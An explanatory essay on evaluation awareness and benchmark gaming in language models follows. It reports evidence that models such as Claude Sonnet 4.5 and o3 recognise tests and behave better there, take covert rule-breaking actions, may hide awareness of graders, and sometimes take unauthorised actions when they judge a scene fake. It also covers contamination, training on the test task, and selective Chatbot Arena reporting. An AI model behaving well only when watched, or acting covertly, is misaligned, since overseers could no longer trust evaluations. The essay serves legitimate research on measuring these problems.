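A model that behaves well only in situations that look like tests can earn a good score without exploiting any fault in the judge or the rubric. Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of staged temptations like the one with Kyle's emails. Such scenes tend to share features that ordinary office work lacks: a damaging secret in the first few messages, nobody watching, and a convenient moment to act. In every scene, training rewards the model for declining to act.

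A model could earn that reward by declining to do wrong in general or by declining when a scene has those features. Training doesn't favour the first habit unless some examples contain a temptation without those features. A test made of similar scenes also can't show which habit the model has learned.

Researchers use the term evaluation awareness for a model's recognition that it is in a test. Its effect on a score is simple arithmetic:

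measured misbehaviour = p × t + (1 − p) × r

If a model recognises 95% of test scenarios and never misbehaves in them, but misbehaves in 20% of the scenarios it takes for real, its measured misbehaviour rate is 1%. A model that misbehaves 1% of the time everywhere gets the same score, although it misbehaves one-twentieth as often in situations that look real.

The model may have overfitted to features of the test scenes without trying to fool anyone, or it may use those features to pursue different aims in different settings. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines these as separate cases but treats behaviour within the test as unable to distinguish them.

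### Claude Sonnet 4.5

The most detailed evidence about a commercial model comes from the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report Anthropic published with the model in September 2025. Anthropic's automated auditor, another model that acts out suspicious scenarios, ran more than 600 investigations of Sonnet 4.5. In about 13% of the transcripts, Sonnet 4.5 refused or objected, saying that the scene looked like a test or a trick.

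Two outside groups tested early versions of Sonnet 4.5. In scenarios from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, the model mentioned being in a test 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, found that Sonnet 4.5 unambiguously mentioned being tested in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. Apollo saw no strategic deception from Sonnet 4.5, but couldn't rule out that the model's awareness of the tests was part of the reason.

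The rise seems to have occurred because Sonnet 4.5 brought up the subject of testing more readily in its own reasoning, not because it was better at recognising tests. When AISI asked the models outright to distinguish tests from real use, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as its predecessors.

To find out whether this awareness affected the model's behaviour, Anthropic's researchers looked for directions in its activations (the numbers it computes as it reads and writes) that correspond to concepts such as "fake or suspicious content". They found some by comparing the activations for two sentences, one describing a scenario as fictional and the other as real. They then suppressed one direction at a time throughout each test, which should make the scenario seem more real to the model.

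| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test | Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved | The same, with a direction suppressed | Sonnet 4 misbehaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots similar to the training scenarios | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9% | about 11% |
| Sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the honeypots, suppressing the most effective direction brought back most of the misbehaviour that separated Sonnet 4 from Sonnet 4.5, though most directions had much less effect. Suppressing ten random directions caused no misbehaviour, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation. On research sabotage, nearly all of the improvement remained.

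Even at its worst, the altered Sonnet 4.5 did at least as well as Sonnet 4 on these tests. It also did no worse than Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1 in 50 longer audit scenarios. Anthropic concludes that awareness of being tested explains part of the improvement on some tests, but not all of it. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, altered in the same way, sometimes misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4 on the honeypots, which suggests that later training also improved the model's conduct in other ways.

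The comparison with Sonnet 4 could be biased in favour of either model. Anthropic did not suppress test awareness in Sonnet 4, which may therefore have behaved better than it would outside a test. Suppressing one direction may have removed only part of Sonnet 4.5's awareness, in which case that model would misbehave more often in a fully convincing scene. The researchers also chose the strength of the suppression by trial and error, and the suppression may have somewhat impaired the model's reasoning.

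Most of the altered model's failures involved following harmful instructions, and few involved pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic suspects that recognising a test simply reminds the model of its ethical principles. That would be less alarming than deliberate deception, but the test would still underestimate how often the model does harm in real use.

### Whether test-like training was the cause

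Alexa Pan and Ryan Greenblatt argue that Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested made it look better behaved than it was, and that training on alignment tests, or material like them, caused the problem.

Several of Anthropic's observations fit this. The honeypots on which Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test more than 80% of the time closely resembled scenarios from its training. It made similar remarks during training, mostly in high-stakes scenarios about its own conduct. Between an early stage of fine-tuning and the finished model, activity for the concept "fake or suspicious content" rose more on the honeypots than activity for almost any other concept, but barely changed on ordinary web pages. Anthropic expects this awareness to be related to the model's broader safety training.

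Claude Haiku 4.5, the other released model trained on honeypot-like scenarios, had the same problem. It recognised one set of tests so often that Anthropic withheld the full results, according to a passage of the system card reproduced on Willison's blog (2025).

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) provides the main evidence against a simple version of the argument. It examines a stage of o3's reinforcement learning that came before any safety training and contained no alignment scenarios. During that stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Working out how a task will be graded helps a model earn many kinds of reward, so awareness of tests can grow without any practice on honeypots.

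However, o3's conduct did not improve as its awareness increased, and in many of the tests it misbehaved about as often as before or more often. A possible explanation for both companies' results is that training for capabilities teaches a model to look for the grader, while training on staged temptations teaches it what the grader rewards. The honeypot scenarios probably contributed to Sonnet 4.5's habit, but it is uncertain how much. Training a copy of Sonnet 4.5 without them would answer that.

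### OpenAI and Apollo's experiment with written principles

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research measured conduct and awareness in the same experiment. They trained o3 and o4-mini not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or strategically hiding information. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo describes the method in a talk, *Can you just train models not to scheme?*:

1. Write half a page to a page of principles, mainly against deception and covert action, with guidance for conflicts between goals.
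2. Have the model work through training scenarios with the principles in view.
3. Keep the cases in which it acted openly and reasoned from the principles.
4. Fine-tune the model on those cases with the principles removed, so that it has to absorb them.
5. Continue with reinforcement learning on similar scenarios, rewarding only the actions and ignoring the reasoning.

In each of the narrow training scenarios, the model could complete a task only by secretly breaking a rule, so the right response was to stop and raise the problem. Training also included near-identical scenarios in which the model could complete the task honestly, which kept it from learning to refuse everything.

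The researchers tested the models in 26 different environments that covered a much wider range of misconduct, including some based on real cases of deception. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, roughly a thirtyfold reduction. People read the reasoning behind every apparent violation and counted only the unambiguous ones. A looser standard would about double all the rates. The gain also held up fairly well in one trained model after a large amount of further training on code, with a rate of 0.8%.

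Both models also mentioned being in a test more often, in about 5% of runs, which was about double o3's earlier rate. Even if all the extra runs with such mentions would otherwise have involved a covert action, they would account for only about three points of o3's nearly thirteen-point fall in covert actions. But this calculation covers only awareness that the models put into words.

The researchers also edited the models' reasoning to see whether awareness of a test changed their behaviour. When they removed remarks about a test and let the model continue, covert actions rose from 13% to 24%. When they inserted such remarks into reasoning that had none, covert actions fell from 24% to 18%. Awareness therefore affects behaviour, although the models took many covert actions despite it.

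The effect may not be general. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites other work in which adding or removing such remarks changed the answers of openly available models only slightly.

### Newer models say less, or more

How often Claude models mention being tested has not followed a steady trend since Sonnet 4.5. AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being in a test without prompting 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. However, when AISI asked the models after the interaction, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of the tests, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Donnelly and colleagues point out that fewer mentions may mean that a model recognises fewer tests, or that it still recognises them but no longer says so.

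In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more than earlier models did. It also reported that Claude Mythos 5, from the same month, had significant awareness of tests and graders that was "not always verbalized".

Some evidence for silent awareness comes from interpreting a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that one such method found signs that the model suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. Of the individual turns, 6.5% showed silent awareness, 0.8% showed awareness only in the text and 9.4% were unclear.

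Anthropic studied Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, with a tool that translates the model's internal activity into sentences. In one long simulated conversation, the tool's output described the exchange as a graded exercise although nobody had mentioned grading, and the model behaved well. In other cases, the model seemed to regard the scene as fake and took an unauthorised action. A test can therefore also make a model look worse than it is, if the model misbehaves because it believes the stakes aren't real. These cases came mostly from an early version of the model and from transcripts already flagged as concerning, so they can't show how common either pattern is.

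Anthropic also says that its tests of Mythos 5.1 used different tools, prompts and detailed scenario designs from those used in training, except where marked. This makes it harder for the model to recognise a test from its training, but a scenario can still look artificial to a model that has never seen one like it.

Some evaluators no longer trust the scores. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned tests so often.

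### More realistic tests

The obvious remedy is to make tests more like real use. In AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, researchers simulated a coding assistant working inside an AI company. A model might recognise the simulation as a test because the environment looked artificial or because of the task itself, and the researchers treated these as separate problems.

To check whether the simulated setting was realistic, AISI took summaries of tasks its own staff had given to Claude, ran them through the simulation and asked models to distinguish the results from records of the real work. The models couldn't do so reliably. But when asked, they could still distinguish the alignment tests from ordinary use, presumably because of the tasks themselves. An assignment that tempts an assistant to weaken another AI's safeguards is unusual, even in a realistic setting.

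None of the three Claude models that AISI tested sabotaged the research, although Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to take part. AISI warns that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, which these tests could miss.

Hobbhahn doubts that realism is a lasting solution, because more capable models will learn to recognise each improved test. A more modest aim is to use tasks that people actually bring to the model. That works for everyday conduct, such as admitting that the evidence is weak, but is much harder for blackmail or sabotage, where real cases are rare and a developer can't put off testing until they occur.

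### When the model says nothing

If a model mentions in 20% of runs that it is being tested, it may also have recognised the test in some of the other 80% without saying so. A speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* asks how much anyone can trust those results, and there is no good way to find out yet. Asking the model afterwards shows whether it can recognise the test, but the question itself may make it suspect one.

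In one test about falsifying records, misconduct by OpenAI's o3 fell from 95.2% to 0.7% between the end of capabilities training and release. Over the same period, its reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model learned to act well for good reasons or learned to keep quiet about the grader.

Donnelly and colleagues tested whether interpretability methods could detect silent awareness. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. The sign showed them whether the model had recognised a test in each run. They then applied three families of methods to the model's internal activity before the sign appeared, and none reliably predicted whether it would appear.

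This is discouraging, because the model mostly relied on conspicuous clues. It produced the sign on 99.7% of MMLU's exam questions but in only 0.2% of runs on staged workplace dilemmas like the one with Kyle, even though the original model had mentioned being in a test of its conduct in 13.5% of those runs. The experiment is therefore better evidence about recognising exam questions than about recognising honeypots. The training may also have changed how the model represents its awareness, which would make detection harder than in an ordinary model.

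A developer could easily lower the reported rate of test awareness by penalising any mention of a test during training. OpenAI warns that this may only teach a model to hide such reasoning better. OpenAI is instead using this reasoning to validate other ways of detecting awareness, while models still write enough of it down.

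## When a public benchmark becomes the target

A benchmark score can be misleading even if the model doesn't detect that it is being tested, because the developer knows which test will be used. The developer can let test questions into the training data, train on similar questions, or test many versions of the model and report the best result. Only the first breaks a clear rule, but any of them can rank a weaker model above a better one.

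| Practice | Effect on the score | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Rises mainly on the leaked questions | A model with the leak passes equally good ones without it |
| Training on the test task | Rises on the whole test, including new questions of the same kind | The better-prepared model leads until its rivals get the same practice |
| Selective reporting | Rises through luck, and perhaps through real differences between versions | The developer with the most attempts has an advantage |

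Even a small leak of test answers into the training data can inflate a model's score. If a model would answer a share *a* of the questions correctly without memorisation, and has memorised the answers to a random share *f*, it scores *a* + *f*(1 − *a*). A model that would otherwise score 60% gets 64% if it has memorised a tenth of the answers.

### Reworded exam questions in an open model

A publicly funded German consortium built Soofi S, a German–English model, and documented its training data in unusual detail. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset called QA-base, which made up about 0.05% of the data for the second stage of pretraining. It was supposed to contain paraphrased training questions from 25 benchmarks, in English and German. Many benchmarks come with training questions separate from their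 test questions, so the consortium was deliberately training the model on the tasks being tested. According to the report, the training data of two other open models, Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3, contains similar material.

The plan went wrong for four of the datasets in QA-base. The team's software chose which part of each benchmark to use by its name, so it would accept test questions published under the label "train". Lightly reworded questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, ended up in the training data.

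The model's score on GPQA Diamond rose from 32.3 to 43.4. That is the rise one would expect if the model had learned the answers to about a sixth of the questions it would otherwise have missed. The training data also contained vastly more ordinary science and reasoning material, so the copies need not explain all eleven points. But the rise was large enough to rearrange the comparison with other models:

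| Model | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 50.0 |
| Soofi S, as reported | 43.4 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 40.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 33.8 |
| Soofi S, before the rise | 32.3 |

Soofi S has the same architecture as Nemotron 3 Nano, so its lead of almost ten points suggested that the German team had chosen its data well. Droste and colleagues attribute the gains in science and reasoning scores mainly to the reasoning-heavy second stage of pretraining. A reader who didn't know about the copies would find that explanation plausible.

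The developers disclosed the problem in a revision of their report. They left GPQA and a withdrawn group of held-out benchmarks out of the model's average scores, and released a version of the dataset without the affected benchmarks. They now check each dataset against a list based on its original publication and search the final training data for overlap with their tests.

Rerunning the benchmark would not have revealed the fault, because a contaminated model scores just as well when somebody else runs the test. Epoch AI, a research group, compared developers' reported GPQA scores with its own runs for models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that most matched closely. Developers therefore seem to report their measurements honestly, at least on this benchmark, but the comparison can't show how they obtained those scores.

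### Giving every model the same practice

Training on the test task is harder to judge, because practising a skill is a normal way to acquire it. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) introduced the term in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* and measured how much such training distorts comparisons.

They tested 56 base models, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on the MMLU exam questions and the GSM8K school mathematics problems. Base models have had no separate fine-tuning for conversation. They divided the models into older and newer groups at November 2023, because around then developers began to mention adding instructions or question-and-answer text to pretraining, or choosing the data by benchmark results.

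Models trained with more computation usually score higher, so a fair comparison has to allow for it. The researchers fitted this formula:

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

Here r is the accuracy of random guessing and C is the computation used in pretraining, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. c is the point where models start to beat guessing, and α sets how fast they improve after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is how much more accurate newer models are at equal computation. θ was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

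The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, which was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions for GSM8K. Older models often improved a lot, while newer ones gained little. The gap shrank to 0.5 points on both tests, too small to distinguish from zero.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also recreated the original gap deliberately by training one copy of each older model on the practice material and leaving another unchanged. The trained copies scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, but the gap disappeared when both copies received further practice.

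They also changed the format of two other benchmarks, ARC (school science) and HellaSwag (everyday scenes). These tests normally check which of four answers the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. The researchers instead listed the four answers and asked the model to choose one, as MMLU does.

| Test | Format | Gap between newer and older models | Gap after equal practice |
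|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Most probable continuation | 0.1 | – |
| ARC | Choice from a list | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | Most probable continuation | 1.2 | – |
| HellaSwag | Choice from a list | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The questions were the same in both formats, so memorised answers can't easily explain a gap that appears in only one. Making the opposite change to MMLU, by no longer listing the answer choices, reduced the gap there from 6.8 points to 0.8. Newer models apparently did better on MMLU mostly because they were better at multiple-choice tests, not because they knew more.

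The extra practice also changed the rankings. Before it, the Qwen 1.5 family looked better than Llama 2, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three families performed about equally well for a given amount of computation. Progress since November 2023 in the best accuracy for a given amount of computation also looked about a sixth as large. Lack of practice partly explained why an ability seemed to appear suddenly in large models. Without practice, models began to beat guessing on MMLU at about 10²² operations of pretraining, but after 64,000 practice examples they did so at about 6 × 10²⁰.

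The case for giving models equal practice before comparing them is strongest for multiple choice, where familiarity with the format is little evidence of what a model knows. It is weaker for GSM8K. Working through 600,000 mathematics problems could teach a model mathematics, in which case the newer models' lead was a real ability that the older models then acquired. Someone who uses a model as downloaded would still be better off with one that can already solve such problems. Equal practice is therefore better suited to comparing how well models can learn a task than how useful they are when released.

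### Practice without a training set

This remedy needs suitable practice material, which many specialised tests lack. The choice of material can also change the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned a small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of several sources. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the source.

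Their alternative uses reinforcement learning on the test itself, in two stages:

1. Give the model one question with a known answer, and reward correct attempts until it has learned the format.
2. Have the model answer each of the other test questions several times. Treat its most common answer as correct, and reward attempts that agree with it.

The second stage needs no answer key. It can work because a model that interprets a question correctly tends to give the right answer more often than any particular wrong one across repeated attempts. The first stage matters because a model that can't yet produce sensible answers has no useful majority answer to train on. Choosing a different first question changed accuracy on MATH500 by less than one point.

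This procedure trains a copy of every model on the test questions in the same way and uses the copies for measurement. Training on test questions can look like contamination, and nobody should report the resulting scores as ordinary results. Wang and Heckel also trained models on half of the MATH500 questions and tested them on the other half. The models did almost as well there, so the gains don't seem to come from overfitting to particular questions.

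They applied it to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. In published results, the fine-tuned versions led the base model by an average of 27 points. When all the models received the same preparation, that lead almost disappeared, and the base model beat several of the fine-tuned versions. The exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from the answers of a much stronger model and kept its advantage.

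Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. Their results fit that conclusion, but their preparation resembles the training that some of the other versions had already received, so the base model may have caught up by learning the same skill in the same way. The result does show that a little training was enough to bring out the skill, and that the 27-point lead was a poor guide to what the models could do after that training.

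Practice can also correct a score that understates a model's ability. On a benchmark that involves diagnosing hospital patients from their history, examinations and test results, base models scored low at first but with practice became about as accurate as human doctors. Their first scores were low because they were unfamiliar with the test, so a hospital that rejected them on those scores would have underestimated them.

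Equal practice does nothing about contamination, since a model that has memorised the answers still knows them after everyone has practised.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Developers can report scores selectively without changing their training data. Chatbot Arena, the head-to-head voting site, let developers test unreleased versions of their models under false names and publish only the score of the version they released. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million comparisons from the site and found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Google had tested 10 in the first three months of 2025, and the researchers found none from academic laboratories. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with these companies on the leaderboard.

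The advantage comes partly from luck, since picking the highest of several noisy scores invites regressional Goodhart. If every version is equally good and each score has a standard error of *s*, the expected size of the advantage is roughly:

| Versions tested | Expected excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 *s* |
| 10 | 1.5 *s* |
| 27 | 2.0 *s* |
| 50 | 2.2 *s* |

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so the standard error, *s*, was about 10. A 17-point difference is therefore ordinary noise, as Arena, which runs the site, pointed out in its response. But a developer who publishes only the higher score exploits that noise. With 27 identical copies and the same error, the best score would typically be about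 20 points too high.

The two sides disagree more about the size of the effect in practice. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but they report a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions in one place and about 100 points from 10 versions in another. The first would require the versions' scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, and the second about 65. Arena objects that the researchers chose the spread themselves. It estimates the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and expects even this to fade as people vote on the released model. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model with an 11-point lead wins about 52% of comparisons, and one with a 100-point lead wins 64%.

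Arena's figure seems more reasonable for luck alone, but real versions also differ in quality. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model that had both looked like good candidates for release. The versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them. Arena regards helping developers find their best version as a benefit. That is fair if the developer releases that version and people value the same things as Arena's voters, but less fair to a rival with a slightly better set of models and only one attempt.

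Private tests also produce training material. Each version receives questions from Arena's users, and Singh and colleagues collected a much larger share of those questions with three versions than with one (19.4% compared with 5.9%). To see what such data could do, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on mixtures containing different amounts of it:

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
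|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions from the site, and a language model decides which model wins. Arena is right that winning on ArenaHard isn't the same as winning votes from people, but the experiment is still a clear case of training on the test task. The win rate doubled, while accuracy on exam questions stayed flat or fell slightly.

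Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score and limiting each developer to about three private versions at a time. The site's May 2025 policy, issued under the name LMArena, is less strict. It lets every developer test several versions and keeps the scores of unreleased versions private. If a developer tested more than ten versions in parallel, the site marks the released model's score as provisional until the model has received 2,000 fresh votes. Fresh votes remove the effect of luck on the score, but the developer still benefits from having had more versions to choose from.

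### Why a known test narrows training

Even if nobody leaks a question and every developer reports a single version, a developer who knows what kinds of task are on the test has a reason to neglect everything else. *Strategic Evaluation*, a 2026 paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues from Stanford and Harvard, analyses this as a game. The evaluator wants a model that does well on every task that matters to society but knows only some of those tasks. The developer wants a high score and may know of tasks that the evaluator has never considered.

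In their simulations, a model has a limited capacity to divide among skills, so that the squares of its skill levels can add up to at most 1. Take four equally important skills, a test that covers two of them, and a score equal to the average level of the tested skills:

| Developer's choice | Skill levels | Test score | Average of all four skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train evenly | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
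| Train for the test | 0.71, 0.71, 0, 0 | 0.71 | 0.35 |

The narrow model wins even though it is worse overall. Keeping the individual questions secret wouldn't prevent this, because the developer only needs to know which skills they test. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published selection of tasks can guarantee the best model for society if it leaves some tasks out. A public rubric makes it even easier to build a narrow model, because it gives the developer both the tasks and the points available for each part of the answer.

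Their remedy is for the evaluator to choose tasks at random and keep the selection hidden. If the developer thinks any of the four skills might come up, training evenly on all four becomes the best strategy. Hiding the tasks can encourage work on skills the evaluator doesn't know about, provided the developer knows about them and thinks they might be tested. A developer who correctly guesses that the hidden test covers only the first two skills will train for those two anyway.

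Hiding tasks makes scores less reliable, because a score based on one random task is very noisy. Using 16 tasks cuts the standard error to about a quarter, but if the developer sees those tasks afterwards, it learns what the evaluator tends to ask. The paper derives an upper limit on the resulting loss that is proportional to m / (m + F), where m is the number of tasks revealed so far and F is the number of tasks that exist. With 400 tasks, the limit reaches 20% of its maximum after 100 rounds if one task is revealed per round, and 80% if 16 are.

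Changing the test helps if the changes fill gaps in what it covers, for example after users report a failure that the test didn't predict. What the developer has learned about the old test then becomes less useful. Truong and colleagues suggest choosing the number of tasks per round, k, to minimise

σ²/k + k / (ρF + k)

where σ² is the variance of scores between tasks and ρ is the speed at which the evaluator corrects gaps. The first term is the cost of noise and the second the cost of revealing too much. With σ = 1 and F = 400, doubling ρ from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the best k from about 8 to 10. An evaluator who updates the test faster can afford to reveal more of it.

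New questions alone may not stop developers from optimising for a benchmark. Chatbot Arena receives new questions every day, but Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of those from December 2024 were repeated word for word the next month. A sample of 33,000 conversations from the site included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. Developers can prepare for the topics users favour without seeing the next month's questions.

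These results come from theory and from simulations with tasks based on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, so they don't show how much real developers narrow their training. The BETR experiments, in which choosing text to suit ten benchmarks lowered scores on others, come closer to showing this. Hidden tests also make it harder for outsiders to check whether the evaluator's questions are good. Updating is slow in practice. According to Truong and colleagues, HELM, a large public collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

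### What a ranking can still show

Moritz Hardt, one of the researchers who proposed equal practice, thinks benchmarks can be useful despite these problems. Inflated scores can still rank models correctly. If every developer's preparation adds ten points, all the scores are too high but the ranking doesn't change. If preparation helps a weaker model more, the better model still ranks higher as long as the extra gain is smaller than the true difference between them.

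Hardt and his colleagues compare the problem to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage because the city lies at 2,340 metres. The organisers didn't try to ban such training, and other athletes took it up. The researchers argue that nobody can reliably detect or forbid training on the test task, so it is better to give every model that training.

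Their results support this. After equal practice, the formula based on computation explained about 99% of the variation between models on MMLU and 96% on GSM8K, so the tests still separated stronger models from weaker ones. According to Wang and Heckel, a later study that Hardt co-wrote found that related benchmarks often rank models differently when models are tested directly, but agree much better after equal practice. Wang and Heckel found the same with two sets of mathematics problems.

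This is a better defence of rankings made after equal practice than of ordinary leaderboard rankings. Developers prepare their models to very different degrees, as the comparison of Qwen, Llama and Pythia showed. Contamination doesn't affect all models equally either, since one developer's training data may include leaked test material that the others' data doesn't. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) notes that on MMLU-CF, a version of MMLU rebuilt to exclude leaked material, scores fall and the order of the models changes. Outsiders can also give a model equal practice only if they can download it or its developer lets them fine-tune it, which excludes many of the models people most want to compare.

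A second defence is that public targets have produced real progress, regardless of how accurate the scores were. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". They can expose methods that don't work. Quanta Magazine reports that a 1987 benchmark from DARPA, the US military's research agency, showed that the most advanced speech systems did no better than simple statistical methods. Interest and funding then declined for years, until the 2012 result on ImageNet revived them. The winning entry, a neural network, was judged by a public score, and the method proved useful far beyond that test.

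ImageNet shows that a public target can lead to a general advance, but it does not show that most gains on public targets are general. Comparing models after giving them equal practice can distinguish some general gains from narrower ones. DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept its lead in mathematics after its rivals had prepared for the same problems, while most of the other fine-tuned models lost theirs. The developers had all aimed at much the same public tests, so models built with a test in mind evidently may or may not really improve.

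The choice of target then matters a great deal. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, writes that raising scores is expensive but well understood, whereas creating a meaningful test for the best models is much harder. Even a good test becomes less useful as models improve. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page says the company no longer runs the benchmark on new models because their scores are close to the maximum. In September 2026, the leading model scored 95.45% and the next 95.20%, a difference of about half a question on the 198-question test.

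## Checking whether an improvement is real

The half-question lead at the top of the GPQA Diamond ranking could easily be luck. A developer who has trained a model towards a set of criteria has the same problem with its own scores, and some others besides. The training data may overlap with the test, the judge may favour the model's style, or the criteria may miss the aim. A developer can separate these explanations by changing one part of the test at a time:

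1. Before writing any training data, set aside one test to guide development and another to open at the end.
2. Search the finished training data for overlap with both tests.
3. Train a comparison model from the same starting point, on the same amount of data that doesn't target the criteria.
4. Give both models new prompts, and grade the answers with the training rubric and the training judge.
5. Have an unrelated judge grade the same answers with the same rubric.
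6. Grade the answers under new criteria for the same aim, written by someone who hasn't seen the training rubric.
7. Ask people who see no rubric which model's answers they prefer.
8. Read transcripts at every stage.

The new criteria belong with the tests in step 1, because someone who writes them after reading the model's answers can easily choose criteria that the answers already meet. Signals such as the exploitation rate and the self-internalization gap can show when to stop a training run, but they don't replace these checks.

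### Tülu 3's two sets of tests

The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) held back some tests when it built Tülu 3, a family of open models. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), the team chose its data and methods using scores on a development suite. It designed a second suite separately, with a different test of each skill, and didn't look at the second suite's scores during development.

The table compares the models after supervised fine-tuning with the finished models:

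| Skill | Model size | Development test | Unseen test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8B | 31.5 → 43.7 | 32.3 → 35.4 |
| Mathematics | 70B | 53.7 → 63.0 | 49.7 → 49.8 |
| Following instructions | 8B | 72.8 → 82.4 | 17.6 → 24.3 |
| Following instructions | 70B | 82.1 → 83.2 | 26.8 → 27.8 |
| Coding | 8B | 86.2 → 83.9 | 11.5 → 7.4 |
| Coding | 70B | 92.9 → 92.4 | 12.2 → 21.6 |

Ai2 concludes that its methods generalise well, and the averages support this. The 8B model gained 3.9 points on the development tests and 2.5 on the unseen ones, and the 70B model gained 2.6 and 3.4. But in mathematics, the 70B model gained 9.3 points on the development test, MATH, and almost nothing on the unseen test. MATH consists of competition problems, while the unseen test covers 56 categories of exercises in algebra and other topics, so the model may have improved at competition problems in particular. The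 unseen coding test has only 148 tasks, so changes in its scores are less informative.

### Searching for overlap

Most searches for copied test items rely on shared runs of words. Ai2 counted a test item as copied if more than half of its tokens fell within eight-token sequences that also appeared in a single training example. It discarded any dataset that matched more than 2% of an unseen test. For the development tests, it sometimes removed only the matching examples, which made up 11.3% of one mathematics dataset.

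This rule catches a problem in which only the numbers have changed, but not a thorough paraphrase. Ai2 also tried comparing meanings, but found it hard to distinguish a paraphrase from a different question on the same subject. *Olmo 3* (2025) acknowledges a similar limit in its own search tool, which counts tokens without accounting for a test question's meaning.

In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked whether the 1,535 tasks they had written to train a model to work in a computer terminal overlapped with benchmark test items. They compared the task instructions with 3,251 items from 12 benchmarks, almost five million pairs. No pair shared 13 tokens in a row. A looser search, for eight-token sequences including mathematical symbols, found 405 pairs. The researchers then selected the 190 pairs that ranked highest on several measures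 of shared wording and gave both texts in full to a GPT-5.6 model, which classified none of the pairs as contaminated.

That is good evidence against copying, but every search that chose pairs for review relied on shared wording, so the searches might have missed a translation or a paraphrase with few words in common. A developer could measure this weakness by rewriting 50 test items, hiding them among the training tasks and counting how many the searches find. The audit covers only the new tasks, not the text that the starting model, Qwen3.5-27B, was trained on earlier.

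A search for benchmark problems in the training data can also be inconclusive. Chanda, Sureka and colleagues (2026), in *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations*, checked 6.07 million training examples against six benchmarks and found no exact copies. However, 275 of the 1,324 hard mathematics problems (20.8%) shared a 13-token sequence with the training data, compared with less than 1% on the other five benchmarks. Standard formulas and phrases can produce such matches, so someone has to read them, and Chanda and colleagues report that these still need checking. Until that is done, their mathematics scores deserve less trust than their scores on the other benchmarks.

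### What to compare the model with

Almost any fine-tuning can change a score, for instance by teaching the model the expected answer format. Comparing the fine-tuned model only with the original therefore doesn't show how much of the change came from using the criteria to specify the data. The comparison should be with a second model fine-tuned on the same number of tokens, using answers from the same teacher in a similar style, so that the main difference is what the examples teach.

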